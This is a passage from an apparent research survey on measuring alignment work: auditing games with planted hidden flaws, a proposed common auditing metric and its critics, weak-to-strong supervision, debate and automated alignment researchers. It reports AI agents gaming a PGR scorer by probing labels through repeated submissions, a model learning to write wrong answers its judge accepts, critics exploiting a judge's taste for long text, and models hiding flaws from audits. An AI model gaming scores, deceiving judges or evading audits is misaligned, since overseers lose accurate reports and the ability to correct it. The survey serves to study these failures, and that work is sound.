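None of these critics wants researchers to give up auditing games. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models built in many different ways, including integrated and distilled models as hard cases, with the planted behaviour equally strong in each. A tool that worked on all of them would be more convincing than one that worked only on models trained on documents. *Three types of model organism* makes a similar argument about studying how dangerous models might behave. If models built through several independent kinds of training all behave the same way, a real system is more likely to behave that way too.

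This depends on the kinds of training differing in the ways that matter. Six of the seven methods in the Lottery experiments add a quirk to a finished model, so a tool could do well on all six by detecting signs of recent extra training. AuditBench varies how it plants its behaviours, but always does so after a model's normal training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the models easier to audit than ones in which a flaw emerged more gradually. They also say nobody knows which kind of training best reproduces the difficulty of auditing future frontier models.

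A more natural approach is to let the flaw arise in a way that could happen in ordinary development. For example, researchers can reward a model for passing programming tests it can cheat on, then study the wider misbehaviour that sometimes follows. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that if a test model and a real one acquire a flaw through roughly the same training, their internal representations of it should roughly match. The drawback is some loss of ground truth. Researchers know the correct answer when they plant a specific behaviour, but when they let misbehaviour develop, they have to find out what the model has learned before they can score anyone else's audit.

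Marks, who took part in both the 2025 game and AuditBench, has proposed using flaws that developers discovered in real models only after deploying them. Researchers could give the old model to an investigator and see whether the investigator finds what the original audit missed. They would know what there was to find from the later discovery, and objections about artificial training wouldn't apply because nobody planted the flaws. There is already some evidence that agents can find natural behaviours. Anthropic reports that its agent for wide searches found several that appear in its published assessment of Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss" in long conversations.

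There would be few tests of this kind, though, and they would contain only flaws that someone eventually noticed. An agent that did well on them might still miss a flaw that a model had reason to hide and that nobody has found. An investigator model's training data may also describe a well-known flaw, which would let the model name the flaw without finding it. Researchers could reduce this problem by using investigator models trained before the flaw became public, but these would probably be less capable than the ones auditors currently use.

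## The proposal to give auditing research one common measure

In August 2025, Samuel Marks proposed organizing auditing research around a common comparison of tools, in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. He defined an auditing researcher's job as building tools that raise an investigator agent's success rate on a standard set of tests. If every researcher ran auditing games with the same investigator agent and the same target models, only the tools would differ, and a higher success rate would mean a better tool.

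The idea came out of Anthropic's work on auditing agents. Researchers could give an agent one tool at a time and measure how much each tool helped. Marks thought this mattered more than the agents themselves, though he expected most readers to be interested in the agents.

He thinks the lack of such a measure causes four problems. The field grows slowly because it is hard to explain to newcomers what useful work looks like. Nobody can tell which lines of research are working, so researchers argue about whether interpretability, for example, deserves more investment than debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. A few senior people effectively set the direction, although they have limited time to advise projects and disagree among themselves. A team usually finds out whether its project went well only from how others receive the finished paper.

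Marks's main example is model diffing, or comparing two versions of a model to find out what training changed. Researchers would typically test a diffing technique by trying it on some models and seeing whether the results look right. Marks wants them to build a tool that shows an investigator agent how the target differs from a reference model, and to count the tool as a success if the agent wins more often with it. One suitable test involves *emergent misalignment*, where a model trained to write insecure code also starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. The agent would have ordinary tools, such as a search of the training data, and would try to discover this wider change with and without the new one.

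The same test could compare different techniques. One example is *fuzzing*, in which researchers add random noise to a model's activations to see if the model reveals something it would normally suppress. Researchers had designed separate evaluations for fuzzing and similar methods, so nobody could say which method was best. Marks wrote that if a technique improved results on a common test, he and his colleagues would probably use it to audit new models before release.

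### What was missing in 2025

Marks claimed only that the success rate had "the right shape" for a progress metric. Open-ended audits had one high-quality target, the model from Anthropic's 2025 game, and outsiders could not yet use even a copy of it. Researchers also had no shared software for adding a new tool to a standard agent.

He also wanted targets with natural flaws, because methods tested only on planted flaws might not work on natural ones. It is hard to count the natural flaws an audit missed, so he suggested re-auditing released models, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

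There was also no set of rules for getting the best performance out of an agent without giving away the answer. Most of the work in an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis. If a researcher knows that one target sabotages the training of its successor, a slight hint in the agent's instructions may be enough for the agent to find the sabotage.

Marks expects that the tests will need updating as models gain memory or start to reason in forms that people can't read. Each update would make new scores harder to compare with old ones, so the measure would work best for comparing tools within one generation of models.

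### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron. His argument, spread over two comments, runs roughly as follows:

1. Great scientific advances introduce new concepts, and no number can compare work in the new concepts with work in the old ones.
2. The bigger the advance, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it will solve. Predicting which puzzles in biology Darwin's theory would clear up was about as hard as coming up with the theory.
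3. A metric fixed in advance therefore directs people towards work within existing concepts.
4. Alignment needs new concepts, because machine learning has pursued scores instead of deep explanations of how AI systems think.
5. A bad metric is worse than none, because it actively leads people astray.

Ngo also thinks the four problems Marks describes are signs of a healthy field. Junior researchers ought to be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing. Good researchers judge their work by whether their theories predict what happens, and don't wait for their peers' approval. Ngo believes that if physicists after Galileo had chosen a number to improve, they would have missed most of the discoveries that followed.

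Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and added that bad concrete problems are too. But he argued that Ngo's reasoning counts against setting any concrete problem in advance, whether or not it includes a metric. Marks had proposed a single metric that every auditing researcher could work on and that could show gradual progress over many years, rather than asking people to invent metrics in general. The useful question, he said, was whether this metric is good, and Ngo had not addressed it.

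### Which steps go through

Ngo's first step is too strong. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. General relativity describes gravity in entirely different terms, and in 1915 Einstein showed that it accounts for this number. Both theories could be tested against the same measurement because it came from observation rather than from either theory. Auditing success is somewhat similar, since an agent gets credit for naming the flaw whatever theory its tools rely on. Explained variance was tied much more closely to one approach, because it applies only to methods that reconstruct activations.

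The same history also supports Ngo's third step, however. For decades, astronomers tried to explain the discrepancy within Newton's theory, and some searched for an unseen planet near the Sun. The discrepancy eventually helped confirm the new theory, but many people trying to explain it had first gone in the wrong direction. Marks's example has the same limitation. He points out that atomic physicists proved their understanding in 1945 by producing a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. But anyone in 1890 whose job was to increase explosive power per gram would have worked on chemistry. Marks grants that researchers may learn which problem an insight solves only after they have the insight. His example therefore shows that hard problems are useful for checking ideas, but not that they are useful for directing research.

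Marks is right that the second and third steps don't depend on numbers. Ngo accepts that researchers should keep track of a field's unsolved problems, so he needs to explain why a score is worse than a list of those problems. One possible reason is that a score rewards small improvements. A team can publish a two-point gain every few months without questioning the test, whereas it gets credit for an unsolved problem only by solving it.

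Both men accept the fifth step, but how much it matters depends on what guides researchers when they have no metric. If ten groups each follow their own judgement, and each has a 30 percent chance of choosing a good direction, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will choose well. If all ten follow a metric that is right 60 percent of the time, that chance falls to 60 percent, even though the metric is twice as reliable as any single group. But if the ten groups follow two senior researchers, each with a 30 percent chance of being right, the chance without a metric is only 51 percent. Ngo's conclusion is therefore strongest when researchers think independently, and Marks complains that alignment researchers defer to others instead.

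Another commenter defended Marks on different grounds, arguing that Ngo's picture of science relies on ideas being easier to check than to produce. In alignment, ideas are often hard to check, so researchers who can't easily verify a theory have to rely on the opinions of the few people who can assess it. The commenter also described alignment as an engineering goal with a science project attached. This is a fair reply to Ngo's claim that researchers get plenty of feedback from reality, because they get much less when the systems in question don't exist yet. But it doesn't show that auditing success is the right feedback to use instead.

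### A perfect score on planted flaws

Several commenters did discuss the particular measure. One wrote that even if an audit found the planted flaw every time, they would hesitate to call a new model aligned just for passing the audit. Researchers don't know what form a model's reasoning takes, so dangerous patterns might take a form that the tools don't detect.

There is now evidence that success on planted flaws may not carry over. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study Marks supervised, looked at behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an agent look for anything unexpected. The agent then edited the prompt to find the cause. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a function's results in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were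 named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

The researchers then showed another agent, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs this agent could also use one of three tools that read activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the agent's predictions here, on either of two target models. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another model had spent a night trying to improve how the agent used the tools.

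Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easier because they add something to the activations that doesn't belong there, such as a concept absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, so the tools show both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, such a connection appeared in the natural language autoencoder's output only 0.6 percent of the time.

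This is a reason for caution about the measure, though the two tests differ in more than whether someone planted the flaw. The agent in an auditing game has to discover an unknown behaviour, while the agent in this study already knew the behaviour and had to predict the effect of one change. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could predict such effects, since some may be unpredictable until someone makes the change.

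The objection becomes more serious if the target is trying to defeat the audit. The commenter who doubted perfect scores expected a capable system to exploit whatever the measure misses. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, largely supported the proposal but worried most that the test models would be unlike the systems he fears. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so investigators can do well just by questioning them cleverly, and he doesn't expect that to work on the systems he fears most. He also noted that a tool might greatly help an AI agent by making up for its weaknesses, but hardly help a person who could simply try harder.

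### Small gains and costly test models

Fabien Roger, one of the researchers on Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, expects most methods to succeed against a given target either almost always or almost never. He therefore cares little whether a tool raises an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 percent. He would rather researchers build targets on which existing methods score zero, then find techniques that score close to 100 percent. Methods that improve a model's capabilities tend to help on many benchmarks, but he expects auditing methods to work on some kinds of flaw and fail on others.

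If Roger is right, an average success rate hides an important difference. On a benchmark of 56 models, a six-point rise could mean that a tool helps a little with every model, or that it reliably exposes about three models that nobody could expose before. The second result would be more valuable to an auditor who already had tools for the other 53. AuditBench only partly fits his prediction. Many results were near the extremes, but the sparse autoencoder, for example, helped the agent win exactly half of its runs against one model. Marks takes intermediate scores more seriously than Roger does. He agrees with Roger that good targets are the hard part, but says the measure also needs agents, because a game that people can play only once can't be used to track progress.

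Good targets also take a lot of work to build. Marks estimated that the model for the 2025 game took one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work. About 30 percent of that probably went into developing the method of training on invented documents, and he guessed that a second model of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 months.

AuditBench's automated methods made targets much easier to produce, but these targets may not have the flaws they are supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning (2026)* screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed. If a model rarely shows its planted flaw, an agent that finds nothing wrong may be making a reasonable judgement, but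 AuditBench would count it as a miss. The benchmark's main results come from its Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more often than ordinary Llama, although that is an easier standard.

Testing the tools also takes many audits. The main AuditBench experiment ran 11,648 (13 sets of tools, 56 models and 16 attempts at each combination). Sheshadri and colleagues considered it impractical to run full audits for every design decision, so they developed their tools on 12 of the models, using the simpler check of tool output. That check often failed to predict whether a tool would help the agent. A researcher in the middle of a project may therefore still have to rely on a proxy for the metric and learn the real result late.

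### A measure for now and a measure for later

A commenter who works on AI control pointed out that a field can have a useful metric in two senses. Researchers may have a number today that helps them choose what to work on, or they may have one they can improve later, when they are dealing with systems that are actually dangerous. The commenter thought Marks was mostly talking about the first sense.

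AI control is research on preventing harm from a system even if it is scheming. The commenter's group chose it largely because it does better in the second sense. In a typical control test, researchers have a model try as hard as it can to get something harmful past its safeguards, and count how often it succeeds. This mainly measures what the model can do, so researchers can run the same test on each new model without knowing its real goals, as long as they can get it to try its best.

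Auditing success is harder to carry over to a new and dangerous system, because calculating it requires knowing the target's flaw, which researchers won't know. They could plant a flaw in a copy of the system and see if auditors find it, as Treutlein and colleagues did with their saboteur versions of Claude. This would test the auditors against a target with the new system's abilities, but it would not show whether they could find a goal that the system had acquired during its own training and had reasons to hide. Another commenter expected the measure to work best for models of intermediate ability, and to mean less once models can reliably underperform on purpose or are scheming.

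For a long-horizon agenda, the second sense matters more in the end, but the first still has value. The commenter on control suggested that researchers divide their effort between improving techniques, using today's measure as a stand-in for a later one, and improving the measure. A rising success rate on today's targets is progress only in improving techniques.

### Adoption in 2026

AuditBench supplied much of what Marks had said was missing. It gave researchers many more targets, a standard agent and open software. Sheshadri and colleagues, including Marks, presented it as a remedy for the lack of a standard test, which had held back work on investigator agents.

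Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used the measure almost exactly as Marks had proposed. They trained about 600 models to have known behaviours, then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make each model describe its own behaviour when asked. When they attached the adapter to AuditBench's models, the standard agent succeeded 59 percent of the time, against 53 percent with the next-best tool. Marks is a co-author of this paper too.

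Even with a common benchmark, this comparison is not straightforward. The current AuditBench paper gives its best tool a success rate of 58 percent, which would reduce the adapter's lead to one percentage point. The two figures may come from different versions of the targets, since AuditBench retrained some of them. Finding out which tool is better would require running both on the same version.

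Other researchers adopted the general idea but used their own tests. *Diff Mining* (2026) resembles Marks's example of model diffing. It compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to each possible next token, and lists tokens that should reveal what the second version learned. An agent then tries to work out the training goal with and without the list, and a grader scores its answers from 1 to 5. *Pando* (2026) gives an agent ten of a model's answers, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and has it predict the model's other decisions. It also varies whether the model explains itself honestly, misleadingly or not at all, to separate what the tool adds from what the model's output already reveals. In part of their study, Wang and colleagues judged tools by how relevant their output was to the planted flaw, without testing whether an agent could use it.

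By late 2026, researchers commonly measured how much a tool helps an agent, but they had not settled on one number. Marks had worked on the studies that followed his proposal most closely.

Early results with the adapter also suggest what the measure rewards. Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to a copy of the reward-seeking model from the 2025 game. The copy revealed 16 of the 52 habits associated with its hidden objective, compared with 2 without the adapter, but it never stated the objective itself. In another test, models described behaviours planted after the adapter's training in 22 to 26 percent of answers, but only 8 to 10 percent when the same behaviours were already present in the model used to train the adapter. Ordinary questioning scored zero in both cases. All of AuditBench's flaws are later additions, so its scores reflect the easier of these two tasks, while an auditor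 of a new frontier model may face the harder one.

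## Supervising stronger models: recovered performance and judge accuracy

Investigators in an auditing game look for flaws in a finished model, while other researchers want to stop flaws from arising in training. Developers train models partly by rating their answers, and a model learns to produce whatever its supervisors rate highly. This works only if the supervisors can tell good answers from bad ones. *Scalable oversight* is research on keeping supervision accurate when a system knows more than the people or models supervising it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Its users could not tell whether the code did what they wanted or was safe to run.

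Researchers study this today by choosing tasks that have known correct answers but that the supervisor does badly. The supervisor has to get good work out of a stronger model without seeing the answers, which the researchers then use to score the result. The hidden answers provide ground truth, as a planted flaw does in an auditing game.

### Sandwiching

The idea goes back to *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers find a task at which a model is potentially better than one group of people but worse than another, and have the less capable group try to get expert-level work from it. The experts must take no part in the training. In Cotra's example, GPT-3 had absorbed a great deal of medical knowledge but tended to answer like a random internet user, and the challenge was for people with no medical training to get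 it to give the best advice it could. Cotra's main argument was that this is practice for what people will eventually have to do with models more capable than anyone.

One commenter replied that people have faced this problem for centuries without solving it well. When a business owner who knows no law hires a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, the contract is usually worse than one written by an owner who is also an expert in contracts.

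Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it does the task well. In the outer loop, experts check whether the non-experts were right, then the researchers improve the method and start again. The aim is a method so reliable that the non-experts succeed on their first attempt, without the experts' check.

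In a first, simplified experiment at Anthropic, people chatted with an AI assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialized exams, and others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
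| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone. But the participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Supervisors of a superhuman system would not have that feedback. The participants were also overconfident. When the researchers combined the participants' votes and kept only the answers with the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, those answers were right 81 percent of the time on the exams and 88 percent on the stories. This overconfidence matters because the inner loop ends when the non-experts feel convinced.

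### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced the human supervisors with small models, which made experiments much faster. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task. Its score is the *weak* score.
2. They had the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a large model on those labels. This gives the *weakly supervised* score.
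3. They trained the same large model on correct answers. This gives the *strong ceiling*.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

PGR = (weakly supervised score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the weak supervisor scores 60, the weakly supervised student 75 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. If the ceiling were 90, the same student would have a PGR of 0.5. A high PGR doesn't mean high accuracy. With a weak score of 60 and a ceiling of 80, a PGR of 0.97 corresponds to 79.4 percent accuracy, so the student still gets about one answer in five wrong.

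Burns and colleagues hoped that a student model trained on faulty labels would do better than copy the faults, because a large model may already be able to do the task from its original training. The supervisor's labels would then only have to show which task to do.

The results varied greatly by task. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80 percent with an added training term that rewards the student for trusting its own confident predictions. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. On the third task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, as a reward model does, the students usually recovered only about 10 percent. This task was the closest to how developers align models,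 and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

For a long-horizon agenda, the trend in recovered performance may matter more than its level. With the supervisor fixed, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on the language tasks but less of it on chess. A researcher who extrapolated to much larger gaps would reach opposite conclusions from the language tasks and from chess.

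### How the experiments differ from the real problem

Burns and colleagues named two main differences, both of which could make their results too optimistic. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so a model trained on human labels might learn to say what a human would say, errors included. The students in these experiments had never learned to imitate small models, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Weak models may also make different kinds of mistakes from people.

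The second difference is that the strong models had read text written by people who could do these tasks. Their knowledge may have been easy to bring out because they had seen examples of it in use. No one has written down superhuman knowledge, so it may be harder to bring out of a model that acquires it in some other way. In a small check, the researchers used an old image classifier to supervise a vision model that had never seen any labels, and the vision model still did much better than the classifier. They present this as a proof of concept.

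Students much stronger than their supervisors often improved early in training, then got worse as they began to fit their supervisors' errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against excessive training on weak labels, based on a theoretical analysis that traces the main limits to the weak model's quality and the training objective.

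### AI agents that raise PGR

PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, so AI agents can try to raise it by themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

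The agents never received the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR score. This let them cheat in ways the researchers had not foreseen. An agent could change a single prediction, submit again, and learn the correct label from whether the score rose. Some agents trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. On mathematics questions, one agent ignored the supervisor and had the student pick the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, says the team detected and disqualified such entries. Even so, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring in effect let the agents tune on the test set.

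Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, changing only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double what people had achieved. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. It relied on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at coding.

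The gains did not carry over when the team tried one of the methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may still be untested at that scale. They suspect they failed to draw out Sonnet's knowledge, since they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between answers. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

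Agents have since worked on reducing other alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes.

### Debate and judge accuracy

Debate is meant to improve the supervisor's judgement, whereas weak-to-strong training leaves the supervisor as weak as it was and relies on the student to do better. In OpenAI's original 2018 proposal, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

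Researchers usually score debate by *judge accuracy*, the share of questions with known answers that the judge gets right after reading the arguments. They compare this with two baselines. In one, the judge answers alone. In the other, called *consultancy*, the judge chooses between two answers after questioning a single AI, which argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest early test, using nine sets of questions, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. Debate clearly improved on a judge answering alone only where the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. It had little or no advantage on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the debaters and the judge had the same information.

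Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a judge gets 70 percent of questions right alone but believes any single consultant. Consultancy then gives 50 percent accuracy, so a debate that leaves the judge at 70 percent would appear to add 20 points without having helped the judge at all. Also, if debaters help mainly by quoting an article the judge can't see, the experiment measures their ability to find evidence, while a superhuman system's advantage would probably also lie in reasoning and many other skills.

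Later work has looked for the conditions under which debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge who can see the whole problem decides whether the solution is right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score (the average of its F1 on correct and on incorrect solutions) by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this as a well-supported hypothesis. They suggest checking both conditions before relying on debate, but checking whether the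 critic is better than the judge also requires problems with known answers.

Most of these judges were weak AI models standing in for people, who can react differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical subjects. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view. Human judges chose the correct statement from a pair 41.3 percent of the time before a debate and 57.6 percent after it, while consultancy did not improve their accuracy. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not statistically significant.

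The result with human judges is encouraging for debate, but the judges were still unreliable, since guessing would have given 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 65.3 percent when the researchers combined several people's judgments in a weighted vote. Researchers who use AI judges to save money may not be measuring how debate would help people.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. Its example is a judge who lets an AI choose an answer and always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90 percent of a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be over 90 percent accurate but provide no oversight, because it would also believe the model if it began to lie.

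They propose measuring how much more an AI gains from arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Their *agent score difference* is

ASD = log p_T − log p_F

where p_T is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_F is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. The judge who believes everything gives 1 in both cases, and the score is 0, as it should be.

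The experiments used a version of the score that avoids infinite values and simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F), which ranges from −2 to 2. Four forms of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone scored 1.24, and four forms of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Letting the judge question a lone consultant made lying more rewarding than it was with no conversation. Debate's advantage over the judge alone is modest, equivalent to raising the average probability for the true answer from about 0.81 to 0.86 at best. The test used 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model.

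This score is closer to the target than judge accuracy because it doesn't reward a protocol for the honesty that models already have. But to calculate it, researchers have to tell a model to argue for a false answer and assume that it argues as a dishonest system would. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and add that some methods may do well in their tests only because those tests have ground truth.

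In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), judges in debates did better as their own general capability rose. But Elasky and colleagues note that success rates for all four kinds of oversight tested in that work fell as the overseen system became stronger.

### Training models by debate

Most of these experiments used debate only to answer questions, whereas the proposal was to train models with it. Google DeepMind has now tried this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). It trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with rewards based only on the verdicts of a weaker model acting as judge. The Gemini model's accuracy rose at first, but then it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques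 of its solutions, and the judge read both. The judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. The paper reports that debate recovered 45 percent of the performance gap, but it uses the model trained without debate as the baseline, while Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor. The judge could solve 66.7 percent of the problems itself, and with that as the baseline, training without debate recovers 56 percent of the gap and training with debate recovers 76 percent. Readers therefore need to know the baseline before they compare PGRs from different papers.

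The steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra points. A developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer to use. But the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

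### The missing ground truth

PGR requires a ceiling, which researchers get by training on correct answers. If developers had correct answers to the questions they care about, they could train on those and would not need weak supervision. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks for which they need scalable oversight. Judge accuracy and the agent score difference also depend on known answers.

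Burns and colleagues accept that correct answers will not be available for superhuman tasks, but reply that they use such answers only to evaluate a method, which runs without them. Bowman and colleagues intend the outer loop to become unnecessary once a method has succeeded on the first attempt across a wide range of tasks, with increasingly capable models. Other sciences calibrate instruments in a similar way. Willard Libby tested radiocarbon dating on objects of known age before archaeologists used it on objects of unknown age.

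The reply is right that it would be unreasonable to reject every instrument calibrated on known cases, but calibration can fail outside the range where it was done. For example, tree rings later showed that many of the older radiocarbon dates were too recent by centuries. Tasks with known answers are ones people have already solved, and the solutions are often in models' training data. Models may also make different kinds of mistakes on tasks without known answers. Bowkis and colleagues expect that when developers train agents against human review, the remaining errors will be mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

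The reply also depends on developing a method without using the correct answers. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against those answers many times while improving them, though they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. The agents that reached 0.97 received scores calculated from the answers throughout. A developer would need to know how often a finished method works on tasks it wasn't tuned for. The agents' two methods helped in three of four trials on new kinds of task and did harm in the fourth, and the one tried on a production model had no measurable effect. Without correct answers, the developer would not have known which of these had happened.

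Burns and colleagues also suggest signs of success that can be checked without knowing the correct answers. A student that has learned the right thing should disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, give consistent answers to related questions, and need only small changes to its original network. These signs could help researchers choose between methods. But a model that has learned to predict human opinion might also be consistent, and disagreement is a good sign only if someone knows that the supervisor was wrong.

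Anthropic hopes to move gradually from tasks with clear answers to tasks without them. If agents found a form of weak supervision that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train the agents to judge work that is harder to score, such as research plans. The method would then be useful where PGR can't be calculated, but it relies on transfer, which has so far been uneven. Elasky and colleagues also describe the transfer of their debate results to hard-to-score work as an untested hypothesis.

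Another difficulty is that the strong models in these experiments had no evident reason to hide what they knew, whereas a scheming model would. Cotra conceded in 2021 that sandwiching projects were not designed to deal with such a model, but expected milder forms of this behaviour to appear first. She thought researchers used to supervising stronger models would be better placed to notice and study them.

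## Automated alignment research: measurable failures and judged proposals

The agents that reached a PGR of 0.97 got a score for every attempt. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme published two studies that show how much depends on having such a score. In one, AI agents worked on alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure, and did better than experienced researchers. In the other, AI models judged which of two research proposals was better. Their answers could be scored only against expert opinion, and nearly all the models did no better than chance.

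### Ten failures with benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce ten known failures, one at a time. The agents worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each failure also had a test that the agents never saw.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Held-out test |
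|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Longer conversations built on a false premise |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | A different family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for needless advantage | New text adventure games |
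| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | Cases under the EU's data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Games that reward unethical choices |
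| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

For each failure, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five other benchmarks. Some of these apply a fixed rule to the answers, and others use a language model as the grader. The result on each benchmark is

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

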